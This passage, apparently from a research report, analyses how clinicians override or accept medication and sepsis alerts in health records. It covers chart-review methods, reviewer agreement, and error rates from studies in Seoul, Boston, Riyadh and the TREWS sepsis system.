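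The reviewers examined 382 alerts, of which the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not overridden. After the review, they counted 355 overrides by adding two categories from their assessment. They do not report how many alerts changed class, but even if all 200 logged overrides are among the 355, the other 155 must have come from the 182 that the log classed as not overridden. At least 85% of the apparent acceptances in the sample were therefore overrides by the wider definition.

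Park and colleagues contrast their override rate of 92.9% with the 61.9% in the earlier study, but the 31-point gap does not measure the effect of re-entered orders because the studies differed in other ways. The earlier study covered 2.7 million alerts from every department in 2016 and 2017, while theirs covered 382 instances, from 2019 and 2020, of 20 medication alerts chosen because doctors often overrode them. The hospital had also replaced its database of drug rules between the two periods. The researchers deliberately sampled roughly equal numbers of logged overrides and non-overrides, so even a perfect review of the sample could not give the department's override rate.

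In an earlier check at the same emergency department, Yoo and colleagues compared their method of detecting overrides in the log with two clinicians' reading of the records and found it 95% accurate. They defined an override by what the doctor did with the order that set off the alert, so the method could be accurate by that definition and still miss a drug that was ordered again an hour later.

Neither definition is clearly right. A doctor who withdraws a drug, checks the patient's kidney function and then re-enters the order has used the alert well, yet Park and colleagues would count an override. Conversely, in McCoy's figures on kidney injury, many clinicians who first overrode an alert changed or stopped the drug within a day. Analysts who want to know what the patient received have to track later changes to the drug order as well as the clinician's first response to the alert.

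### Whether the selected reasons can be trusted

The reasons clinicians select could in principle separate good overrides from bad ones. In Riyadh, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, but for 37.7% of overrides they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected". For another 43.4% they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. More than four in five overrides therefore had no usable explanation.

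The more specific reasons were not always reliable either. Doctors selected "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those selections must have been responses to other kinds of warning. Doctors rarely entered free text, and 68% of the 13,461 entries were meaningless characters such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the rest were informative, such as a note that a patient's refills were due at different times and the doctor had issued all the prescriptions together.

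Elsewhere the most common reasons sound more clinical. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 6,551 overrides at a tertiary hospital. Doctors said they would monitor the patient in 33.0% of them and adjust the dose in 27.1%. If they did, many of the overrides would have been safe.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether clinicians did what they had said they would do. They studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where a committee had already cut back the drug interaction rules to reduce false alarms. Clinicians overrode 14,966 (60.2%) of the 24,849 alerts for interactions likely to cause serious injury. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They excluded overrides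 of drug combinations they considered too dangerous, then searched the records of the remaining 338 for the promised action. Monitoring counted if the clinician ordered the relevant test in time, for example within two weeks for the heart drug digoxin or three weeks for a clotting test.

| Reason selected | Overrides checked | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | Clinician ordered the test in time in 43 (35.5%) |
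| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | Clinician adjusted the dose, or monitored where the alert gave no dose, in 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Patient had taken both drugs for long enough in 63 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | Notes contained a possible reason in 70 (87.5%) |

The notes most often contained a justification when clinicians chose "other", the least informative reason. Clinicians most often failed to follow through when they chose the most reassuring reason. Follow-through did not improve with experience. Based on the percentages that Slight and colleagues report, staff physicians carried out the intended action after about 47% of their overrides, compared with about 75% for other clinicians.

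The monitoring result, 78 omissions in 121 opportunities (64%), is nearly a human error probability. But these clinicians were the heaviest overriders in the practices, and others may follow through more often. Some may also have picked "will monitor" as the quickest way past the alert, in which case they never intended to order a test and their error was choosing that reason. The record might also omit tests that specialists ordered in other systems. Even so, an analyst cannot treat "will monitor" as evidence that anyone monitored the patient.

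### Fast responses and habit

Some systems record how long an alert stays on the screen. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where 53,106 inpatient alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. Doctors in Singapore were faster with the catheter alert, dismissing 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds the first time a doctor saw the alert to 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time.

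Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether this was habit. They gave each doctor a "habit strength" that started at zero and changed after every alert:

new strength = old strength + α × (latest action − old strength)

The latest action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly habits form. If α is 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise habit strength from 0 to 0.65, and one response other than a dismissal then lowers it to 0.59. A one-standard-deviation increase in habit strength was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on α. Stronger habits were also associated with faster dismissals. The pattern held for interns, residents, fellows and senior specialists.

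The alert suited this kind of study because the hospital had built it specially and the researchers had data from its first day, so no doctor had already formed a habit of dismissing it. They also compared each doctor with the same doctor at other times, which removes fixed differences in skill or temperament. But they measured habit as a weighted average of past dismissals, with recent ones counting most, so a doctor with a sound reason for every dismissal would score as highly as one who dismissed every alert without reading it. A doctor may have good grounds for dismissing the alert many times in a row if a patient needs a catheter for several weeks. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of alerts a doctor had received about a patient, but they did not assess whether the patient still needed the catheter. They also caution that they studied only one alert, could not fully account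 for fatigue from other alerts, and did not show that habit caused the dismissals.

A doctor who dismisses an alert in under a second has not had time to read a guideline and reopen the chart, but the response time does not show what the doctor already knew. The wording of the catheter alert never changed, so a doctor who had seen it dozens of times had no need to read it again. A doctor who had examined the patient a minute earlier might dismiss it instantly and correctly, while another who knew nothing about the patient might click just as fast. Slow responses are hardly easier to interpret, because the doctor may be weighing the advice or talking to a colleague. To learn whether fast dismissals are worse, researchers would need to compare how often fast and slow dismissals are wrong.

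Doctors' own accounts suggest that they dismiss some alerts quickly because they don't read them. In the survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread, although 76% found alerts helpful. The researchers then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts had probably had little influence on prescribing, either because doctors ignored them or because the alerts gave no useful information.

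### Repetition, workload and time of day

If repeated alerts wear clinicians down, override rates should rise with exposure. Cha and colleagues found such a rise in Seoul. The trend changed after twelve months, and the average doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months of the study than in the first twelve. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. But alerts also became more frequent at around the same time, so the patients, prescriptions or rules may have changed too. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the additional overrides were appropriate.

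Other evidence on whether override rates rise over time is mixed. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy alerts at two large US medical centres rose only from 83.3% to 87.6% between 2004 and 2013. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports an override rate for gene-based painkiller alerts of 40% in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% again in 2024.

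Comparisons between clinicians are harder to interpret than trends. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* concerns drugs that may be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode 70% on average. Repetition may have made the first group less attentive. But these prescribers may also treat more patients with long-standing kidney disease, for whom they have already chosen a drug and dose.

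Logs rarely record workload directly, and the number of alerts is a crude substitute because it leaves out most of a clinician's work. Severity of illness is another rough measure of pressure. Yoo and colleagues found that doctors in a Seoul emergency department overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. The opposite pattern would be more likely if urgency were the main reason for careless overrides. Doctors may take more care over sicker patients, or the alerts for those patients may be more relevant.

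Timestamps would also let analysts compare override rates by hour of the day. Wang and colleagues adjusted for ward rounds, the day of the week and the month, but not the hour. A higher override rate at night would not by itself point to tiredness, because night staff also see different patients and place different orders, and in many hospitals more of them are junior.

### Alert fatigue and the loss of old logs

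Researchers often use override rates as a stand-in for alert fatigue without defining it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for a working definition. Only one review gave a definition, which was the number of alerts. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found no consistent measure. Without a consistent measure, researchers can easily reason in a circle, inferring fatigue from a high override rate and then citing fatigue as the cause of that rate.

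Ray and colleagues suggest that fatigue is a more plausible explanation when clinicians override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, since someone who has stopped paying attention would not distinguish between them. The Riyadh figures are ambiguous. Doctors overrode 90% to 98% of alerts in seven of the eleven categories, including ones as different as drug interactions and missing records of height and weight. But they heeded almost every stop-order alert, so they had not stopped noticing alerts altogether.

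Ray and colleagues suggest that a better measure would be a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. They have not yet tested it. Reviewers would have to judge responses, and a hospital would have to keep its records long enough to establish the baseline.

Thomas and colleagues report that Veterans Affairs keeps its detailed logs, which trace each step a rule took, for only 30 days. After that, only a list of the pop-ups that appeared remains. Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules, and they usually learn that a rule has broken only if a clinician files a report. If a rule began to misfire two months ago, the team can no longer trace what it did then. An analyst who finds an override from that period may therefore be unable to tell whether the clinician dismissed sound advice or a faulty alert. Anyone who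 plans to review overrides there has to save the detailed logs within 30 days.

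## Chart reviews that judge whether responses were right

Researchers use chart review to find out which responses were errors. Experts read the patient's record afterwards and judge whether the clinician responded well. Most reviews of medication alerts have covered only overrides. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected. This variation comes partly from the clinicians, and partly from how often the software was right and what the reviewers accepted as a good reason for an override.

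### How reviewers judge an override

A study in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston followed the usual steps. Between July 2016 and April 2017, clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts about doses, allergies, drug interactions, older patients and kidney function. The researchers reviewed only the 2,448 overrides of alert subtypes that a pilot study had found frequent and potentially harmful. A group from several professions wrote criteria for each type of alert and revised them until everyone agreed. The criteria included whether the patient had already taken the drug at home without a reaction, or was receiving it for comfort at the end of life. Two pharmacists independently judged every override and discussed their disagreements, and a physician decided any that remained. They found 81.6% of these overrides appropriate.

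Other reviews followed much the same steps, usually with smaller samples:

| Setting and alerts | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| US outpatient clinics, several types | 600 | About 53% |
| US hospital with 793 beds, several types | Overrides from a three-year period | About 60% |
| Primary care near Boston, drug interactions (Slight and colleagues) | 496 | 68.2% |
| The same primary care practices, kidney function | 289 | 29.4% |
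| Boston intensive care, five types | 2,448 | 81.6% |
| Two Riyadh hospitals, ten types | 307 | 79.5% |

Whether reviewers judge an override appropriate depends more on the type of alert than on the setting. In the outpatient study, they approved 92% of allergy overrides but only 12% of kidney overrides. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of evidence on patient safety, also concludes that the appropriateness of overrides depends largely on the type of alert. Even within one type, the drug matters. Poly and colleagues list three intensive-care studies of dose alerts, in which 43.9%, 85% and 88.8% of overrides were judged appropriate. The lowest figure comes from 41 overrides in the Boston units, three-quarters of them for benzodiazepine sedatives. In the study with the highest figure, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support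 overrides*, the most common drug was insulin.

### Good overrides and bad alerts

All of these percentages are shares of overrides, whereas a human error probability is a share of correct alerts. Most overrides can be appropriate even when clinicians reject most of the correct alerts. In the invented ward, clinicians who override 90% of alerts at random reject 90 of the 100 correct alerts, yet a reviewer would call 90% of their overrides appropriate.

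Clinicians' overrides therefore look better as the software gets worse. This seems to have happened with kidney alerts in the Boston intensive care units. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers approved 27% of kidney overrides there from 2009 to 2011, when the hospital used its own software, and 87.5% after it moved to a commercial system. The hospital had tailored its old rules over many years. The commercial rules added warnings about electrolytes such as potassium. These warnings accounted for half of the kidney overrides in the later study, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant. The approval rate probably rose mainly because clinicians were rejecting worse alerts, not because they had become more careful.

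The interaction warnings in those units had similar faults. When a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software warned against giving both, because it still counted the drug the doctor was stopping. Overriding that warning was right but took little skill.

If clinicians override nearly every alert and most of those overrides are wrong, a review of overrides alone can still show that the error probability is high. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that the 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95% of their kidney alerts, and that reviewers judged 71.6% of the sampled overrides inappropriate. That amounts to about 68 wrong overrides per 100 alerts. The five alerts they accepted could all have been correct, so at most 73 of the 100 were correct, and these clinicians rejected at least 93% of the correct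 ones. The other prescribers overrode 79% of their alerts, and 68.4% of their sampled overrides were inappropriate, which gives about 54 wrong overrides per 100 alerts and an error probability of at least 72%.

The two groups had similar shares of appropriate overrides, 28.4% and 31.6%, but the heavy overriders made about a quarter more wrong overrides per alert. These limits assume that the sampled overrides represent each group's others and that an alert was correct whenever reviewers faulted the override. The second assumption is reasonable here because the reviewers approved overrides mainly when the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly or was close to the drug's threshold.

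### When the selected reason affects the verdict

Slight and colleagues' 68.2% comes from the heaviest overriders, so it may not apply to other clinicians. It also depends on how the reviewers sorted the cases. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the 496 overrides using reference works on drug interactions. They rejected 158, including 45 that risked a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 that risked serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to drugs that raise serotonin.

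However, the screening also depended on the reason the clinician selected for the override. If the reason was "patient has already tolerated combination" or "other", the case went forward to a full chart review and counted as appropriate. All 78 overrides with the first reason and all 80 with an unexplained "other" passed. By subtraction, 97 of the 158 rejected overrides came from clinicians who had promised to monitor the patient, and 49 from clinicians who had promised to adjust the dose. Some of the apparent difference between good and bad overrides may therefore reflect which reason the clinician selected.

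Clinicians did what their selected reason implied in only 214 of the 338 remaining cases. Counting an override as right only if the clinician also followed through lowers the share of right overrides from 68% to 43%. Both figures are valid, but the first covers only the decision to prescribe, while the second also includes the care that made that decision safe.

### Whether wrong overrides harm patients

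The Boston intensive-care researchers also looked for adverse drug events, or injuries from a medication. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, and 56 of those overrides preceded a possible or definite event. The rate was 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who judged the events did not know how their colleagues had classified the overrides, which makes the sixfold difference more credible.

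The two rates fit a total of 56 events only if about 80 of the 1,636 administered drugs followed an inappropriate override. The reviewers had judged about 450 overrides inappropriate, so most of those orders apparently never led to a dose. Perhaps someone cancelled them, or the drug was to be given only on request and the patient never needed it. By the same arithmetic, only about 13 of the 56 events followed inappropriate overrides, and about 43 followed appropriate ones. An analyst who used patient injuries to find wrong overrides would therefore mostly find overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate.

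Second, the link may be partly built into the definitions. Most of the serious events, 36 of 50, were prolonged QTc intervals, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to dangerous rhythms. The researchers counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as an event. They also judged the override partly by the patient's QTc before treatment. Patients who started with a long interval were therefore more likely to have their override judged wrong and more likely to cross 500 milliseconds, whatever effect the drug had. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and organ failure but not for the starting QTc. In the one life-threatening case, a fatal cardiac arrest that the override may have helped to cause, the patient's interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission.

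Other studies have too few adverse events to settle the question. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes a retrospective study of intensive care that began with more than 47,000 overrides. The study also found that adverse events were more likely after wrong overrides, but it recorded only seven events.

### A four-cell table from Seoul

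Park and colleagues judged the alerts as well as the responses, so their emergency-department study comes close to filling the whole table that a human error probability requires. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for each alert, reviewed the records independently and settled differences by discussion. Among 382 alerts, they found:

| | Doctor accepted | Doctor overrode | Total |
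|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically relevant alert | 13 right | 15 wrong | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 wrong, 6 undecidable | 340 right | 354 |
| Total | 27 | 355 | 382 |

Only 4% of the overrides were wrong (15 of 355), but those same 15 decisions give an error probability of 54%, because the doctors received only 28 relevant alerts. The pattern reverses for acceptances. At least 30% of them were wrong (8 of 27), but the doctors wrongly accepted only about 2% of the irrelevant alerts (8 of 354).

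The six undecidable cases make the share of wrong acceptances uncertain. Park and colleagues count overrides by adding the 15 and the 340, which leaves these six among the acceptances. But they also say they could not judge some responses because the system records no reason for an override, which suggests that some of the six were overrides. If all six were, doctors accepted 21 alerts and 8 of those acceptances (38%) were wrong. If all six were wrong acceptances, the share would be 14 of 27 (52%).

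Of the 382 alerts, 28 were relevant and 355 were overridden. Based on these totals alone, the number of wrong overrides could have been anything from 1 to 28. If doctors had overridden the same number of alerts at random, about 26 of the overrides would have been wrong. The actual figure was 15, which suggests that they could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones, though far from perfectly.

The doctors' judgement is visible only when the review follows the order beyond the first click. The log classed 14 of the 28 relevant alerts and 186 of the 354 irrelevant ones as overridden, so the first responses separated the two groups hardly better than chance. Comparing these counts with the final table shows that, where doctors had first withdrawn the drug, they entered it again after at least 154 of 168 irrelevant alerts but only one of 14 relevant ones. They seem to have distinguished relevant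 alerts from irrelevant ones in the hours after the alert.

This result may be circular, because Park and colleagues define a relevant alert as one that suits the patient's condition and "actually helped the physician order the prescription". A reviewer who sees that a doctor changed the order may be more likely to say that the alert helped. The reviewers cannot have applied the definition strictly, since they called 15 overridden alerts relevant, but it could still make the doctors look more discerning than they were.

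### How the Seoul sample affects the error rate

The 54% also depends on the sample, which covers 20 often-overridden alerts. For each alert, the researchers took up to ten logged overrides and up to ten logged non-overrides, so the sample contains about as many of each, although overrides were much more common in practice. For five of the alerts, they found fewer than ten non-overrides among 271 to 378 firings, which implies that doctors overrode about 97% or more.

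This matters because nearly all the wrong overrides were among the logged ones. If doctors override 90% of such alerts and the reviewers' findings hold within each group, the 900 logged overrides out of 1,000 alerts would include 63 relevant alerts, all wrongly overridden. The other 100 alerts would include about eight relevant ones, nearly all heeded. Doctors would then have wrongly overridden about 64 of 71 relevant alerts, an error probability of 90%. At the 61.9% override rate that Park and colleagues quote from their previous study, the error probability would be about 63%.

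The 20 alerts also carry equal weight in the sample despite differing in frequency. Each reviewed case about sodium bicarbonate represents 106 alerts, while each about the antibiotic cefditoren represents 25. There are also only 28 relevant alerts. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 54% would run from about 36% to 70%. The Seoul figures show how to calculate both error probabilities, but they are poor estimates of either for the whole department.

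### Two meanings of an appropriate alert

Reviewers in Riyadh judged 80.1% of alerts appropriate, while those in Seoul found only 7.3% clinically relevant. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the Riyadh software was eleven times as accurate. In the Riyadh study, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, reviewers counted an alert as appropriate if it followed the rule that generated it. A duplicate-drug warning counted as appropriate if the patient's list contained the drug twice, even when the doctor had good reason to prescribe two strengths.

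The Riyadh team judged the override separately from the alert, taking the patient's circumstances into account. Of 307 overridden alerts, 246 were appropriate by the rule, and 244 of the 307 overrides were appropriate for the patient. At least 183 cases must be in both groups, so doctors were right to override at least 74% of the overridden alerts that reviewers called appropriate. An analyst who took "appropriate alert" to mean "correct advice" would label all of those justified overrides as errors.

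Malfunctioning software would fail the Riyadh standard, so the standard is useful for maintaining rules but cannot identify a wrong override.

The Riyadh percentages also need reweighting. The reviewers examined roughly equal numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate-drug warnings account for nearly four in five overrides. If each type counts in proportion to its overrides, the share judged appropriate rises from 79.5% to about 87%. Most of that estimate depends on just 37 overrides of duplicate-drug warnings, 32 of which the reviewers judged appropriate. In a pilot sample drawn at random from all alerts, the same team had judged only 54 of 92 overrides (59%) appropriate. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The reviewers developed their criteria during the pilot, so their standard may have shifted between the two rounds.

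### Evidence on accepted alerts

Reviewing only overrides can give a one-sided picture of clinicians' judgement. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the Boston alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides in their sample inappropriate. This review left out the nearly 98% of alerts that clinicians accepted, and following some of them may have deprived patients of useful drugs. The researchers suggested that clinicians accepted these alerts because they were the most specific to the patient, but did not test this by reviewing the acceptances.

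Few researchers have studied both overrides and acceptances. Park and colleagues could cite only three earlier evaluations of how physicians responded, one of which concerned the unintended effects of an alert that was almost impossible to bypass. In their own study, they found eight wrong acceptances, cases in which the alert was irrelevant and the doctor's response was inappropriate. These cases, all from one emergency department, are the most direct evidence on wrongly accepted medication alerts.

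*Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (2003), an older study, reviewed far more accepted alerts but reported less about them. It covered 3,481 consecutive alerts from five practices in Boston, where physicians overrode 91.2% of allergy alerts and 89.4% of high-severity interaction alerts. Reviewers examined the charts for 67 alerts after which the physician did not prescribe the drug and 122 after which the physician did. They judged 36.5% of these 189 alerts inappropriate, or about 69. The published summary does not divide the inappropriate alerts between the two groups, so physicians could have heeded anywhere from 0 to 67 of them. Physicians heeded at most 67 of the remaining 120 or so alerts, so they must have overridden at least 53 alerts that the reviewers did not fault.

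Poly and colleagues list this study as finding 63.5% of overrides appropriate. That figure equals 100% minus 36.5%, so it appears to be the share of alerts that were sound. Their table also gives a 94.6% override rate for interaction alerts, while the original summary gives 89.4%. The mix-up over appropriateness is the more serious error, because a high share of sound alerts generally makes overrides less defensible. Anyone pooling these studies should check whether each percentage describes the alert or the response.

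The 2003 study found no adverse drug events after the 67 heeded alerts and three after the 122 overrides, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But counting adverse drug events is a poor way to find wrong acceptances, because it covers only injuries from taking a drug. It would miss a patient whose infection worsened because the doctor followed an alert and withdrew the best antibiotic. Reviewers would also need to look for delayed treatment and weaker substitutes.

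It can be hard to tell from prescriptions even whether a clinician overrode or accepted an alert. In *Clinicians’ Assessments of Electronic Medication Safety Alerts* (Weingart, Simchowitz and Shiman, 2009), 63% of surveyed clinicians said that in the previous month they had responded to an alert by doing something other than stopping or changing the prescription. A doctor might continue the drug but warn the patient about symptoms, which the log records as an override. To judge such cases, a reviewer has to see what else happened to the patient around that time. McCoy and colleagues proposed a dashboard for this, with one view of the alert and another of the patient's full history.

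### How far reviewers agree

A chart review is only as good as its reviewers' judgements, so most teams check whether two people reach the same verdict. The usual measure is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the override studies that Poly and colleagues collected. In the Riyadh pilot, kappa was 0.71 for overrides and 0.62 for alerts. In Seoul, it was 0.47 for the relevance of alerts and 0.28 for the appropriateness of responses.

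One reason for the gap is that kappa falls when nearly every case gets the same verdict. If two reviewers each approve 92% of responses, as the Seoul panel did overall, they will agree on 85% of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.28 would then mean that they agreed on about 89%, which is better than the kappa suggests but still leaves many disagreements compared with the number of errors. The Seoul reviewers found 23 inappropriate responses among 382. They would have found the same number if every response had been right and they had mistakenly faulted 6% of them. Discussing disagreements reduces this risk but cannot remove mistakes that all the reviewers share.

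The kappas also measure different things. Slight and colleagues' kappa of 0.84 comes from 80 charts in which two people checked whether the clinician had carried out the intended action. Finding a blood test in a record is much easier than judging whether a prescription was wise. In the Boston intensive care units, the pharmacists agreed on 92.1% of cases, with a reported kappa of 0.89. For a yes-or-no verdict with 81.6% approved, 92.1% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.74, so the reported kappa may be based on something more detailed than the final verdict.

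Explicit criteria probably explain much of the agreement between reviewers in the override studies. For the outpatient kidney alerts, six clinicians revised their criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of a trial sample of 50 overrides. Two of the researchers then judged the main sample and reached a kappa of 0.93. That kappa shows that trained people can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule is right or that other physicians would accept it. The Seoul reviewers also wrote criteria, but theirs may have left more to judgement, and the reviewers had no override reasons to guide them.

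Clinicians may agree very little when the question is broader. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed real hospital admissions to AI systems, which had to recommend tests and treatments at each stage. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it risked moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. An AI judge had already flagged all 50 as errors, and a sample with so little variety tends to lower kappa. The ratings also concern recommendations made by software rather than by clinicians at the bedside.

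But agreement remained low in the main study, which had a much broader sample and gave annotators written scoring guidance. On a related measure that also runs from 0 for chance to 1, agreement among groups of three annotators was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, 0.28 on the clinical validity of decisions and 0.23 on potential harm. Annotators could compare a diagnosis with a documented answer, but for the other two they had to decide how long a doctor could reasonably wait for a test or how likely a complication was. Judging an override can be like the first task if the criteria give a laboratory threshold, or like the other two if they ask whether the prescription was reasonable.

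A high kappa does not rule out hindsight bias. Two reviewers who know that a patient later bled may agree that the doctor should have heeded the warning, and both may be unfair to the doctor, who did not know what would happen. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators the final diagnosis, which helps to reveal missed risks but invites this bias. To limit it, they showed only the evidence available at the time of each decision and did not let annotators revise a rating after moving on to later events. In the Boston intensive-care study, the people judging adverse events did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate, but the researchers do not report keeping the pharmacists who judged the overrides from knowing what happened to the patient.

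## Clinicians' recorded responses to sepsis prediction alerts

Sepsis alerts predict a diagnosis, and the health record later shows whether the patient met the criteria for it. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of clinicians' responses with diagnoses automatically, which avoids the cost of chart review and disagreements between reviewers. However, the criteria depend partly on the tests and treatments that clinicians order, so a response to an alert can affect the diagnosis that researchers later use to judge it.

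Sepsis affects about 49 million people a year worldwide and kills about 11 million of them, according to estimates that Boussina and colleagues cite. It is hard to recognise early because signs such as fever and a fast heart rate have many other causes. Under the Sepsis-3 consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and their organ dysfunction score rises by at least two points. When researchers apply this definition to old records, they usually infer that clinicians suspected an infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics.

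### What each system asks of its user

TREWS, which Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals, flags possible sepsis with an icon that does not interrupt anyone's work. A provider (a physician or a senior clinician such as a nurse practitioner) can click the icon, see why the alert appeared and record whether the patient has sepsis now. Henry, Adams and colleagues analysed two years of these responses in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (2021). Nobody required providers to evaluate the alerts, but they evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

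Nurses at UC San Diego can acknowledge a COMPOSER sepsis alert in three ways, but only "No infection suspected" records an opinion about the diagnosis. Nurses closed 5.9% of alerts without acknowledging them and said they would notify a physician in about 55% of cases. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts per month, so these responses are a poor guide to how nurses would handle several alerts a day.

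The Epic Sepsis Model is made by Epic Systems, whose health record software many US hospitals use. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital decides which score triggers an alert. For the first version, a University of Michigan committee chose six, within Epic's recommended range of five to eight (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems and found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. Two hospitals' response rates to "the Epic alert" may therefore come from alerts that differ greatly in accuracy.

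Staff at a major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023, according to an opinion article, Mirugwe (2026), *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Mirugwe attributes the figure to a 2024 paper by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. That paper covers early warning scores in general. Mirugwe does not name the health system, give the number of alerts or explain what counted as an acknowledgement.

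Another reason for caution is that Mirugwe misreports a result from Kamran and colleagues, writing that Epic's model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. They report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases. The 13% figure may be accurate, but an analyst should not use it without the original count. Even if it is accurate, an analyst could not tell from it whether staff ignored the other 87% of alerts or acted on them without clicking.

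### TREWS responses compared with later diagnoses

The TREWS log is the most useful of the three because providers answered a question about the diagnosis and researchers later checked most of the answers. Between April 2018 and March 2020, the system screened 469,419 encounters, each a single emergency visit or hospital stay, and flagged 31,591. By the researchers' criteria, 9,805 encounters involved sepsis, and TREWS had flagged 8,033 of these (82%). In the other 1,772, providers had no alert to accept or dismiss.

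Henry and colleagues give enough totals to fill in all four cells for the alerts that providers evaluated:

| | Provider confirmed sepsis | Provider dismissed the alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient met sepsis criteria | 5,388 | 2,215 | 7,603 |
| Patient did not | 5,256 | 15,384 | 20,640 |
| Total | 10,644 | 17,599 | 28,243 |

These counts come from the 2021 preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in 2022 as *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*. The published abstract gives the same main rates: 82% of sepsis cases flagged, 89% of alerts evaluated and 38% of evaluated alerts confirmed.

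If the later diagnoses were all correct, providers wrongly dismissed 29% of alerts for patients with sepsis and wrongly confirmed 25% of alerts for patients without it. On the same assumption, 49% of confirmations and 13% of dismissals were wrong. The later diagnoses are needed to estimate these error rates, because the totals alone would be consistent with providers having dismissed anywhere from none to all of the 7,603 correct alerts.

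The two rates correspond to a signal detection sensitivity, *d*′, of about 1.2. An ideal decision-maker with that sensitivity would produce the same rates if the benefit of heeding a correct alert were about two and a half times the harm of heeding an incorrect one. Many clinicians would place a higher value on catching sepsis, and by that standard the providers should have confirmed more alerts and accepted more false alarms.

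Providers' quick evaluations matched the later diagnosis slightly better than their slow ones. Among alerts evaluated within an hour, providers dismissed 27% of those for patients with sepsis and confirmed 24% of those for patients without it. For alerts evaluated after more than six hours, the figures, calculated by subtraction, were 37% and 28%. Providers may have answered quickly when the diagnosis was obvious and left the harder cases until later, so the difference does not show that waiting made them less accurate.

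Providers recorded no evaluation for 3,348 alerts, and 430 of those patients (13%) met the sepsis criteria, almost the same share as among dismissed alerts. Some providers may have looked at the icon and decided that the patient did not have sepsis, while others may have started treatment without recording an opinion. Counting all 430 as wrong dismissals would raise the error rate for patients with sepsis from 29% to 33%.

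### Which alerts providers dismissed

Henry and colleagues also looked for factors that made providers more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis. They included only patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, received antibiotics within 24 hours after it and had a provider's evaluation within three hours. The antibiotics had to continue for at least four consecutive days, or until the patient died or moved to a hospice or another acute-care facility. Providers had dismissed 712 (29%) of the remaining 2,463 alerts.

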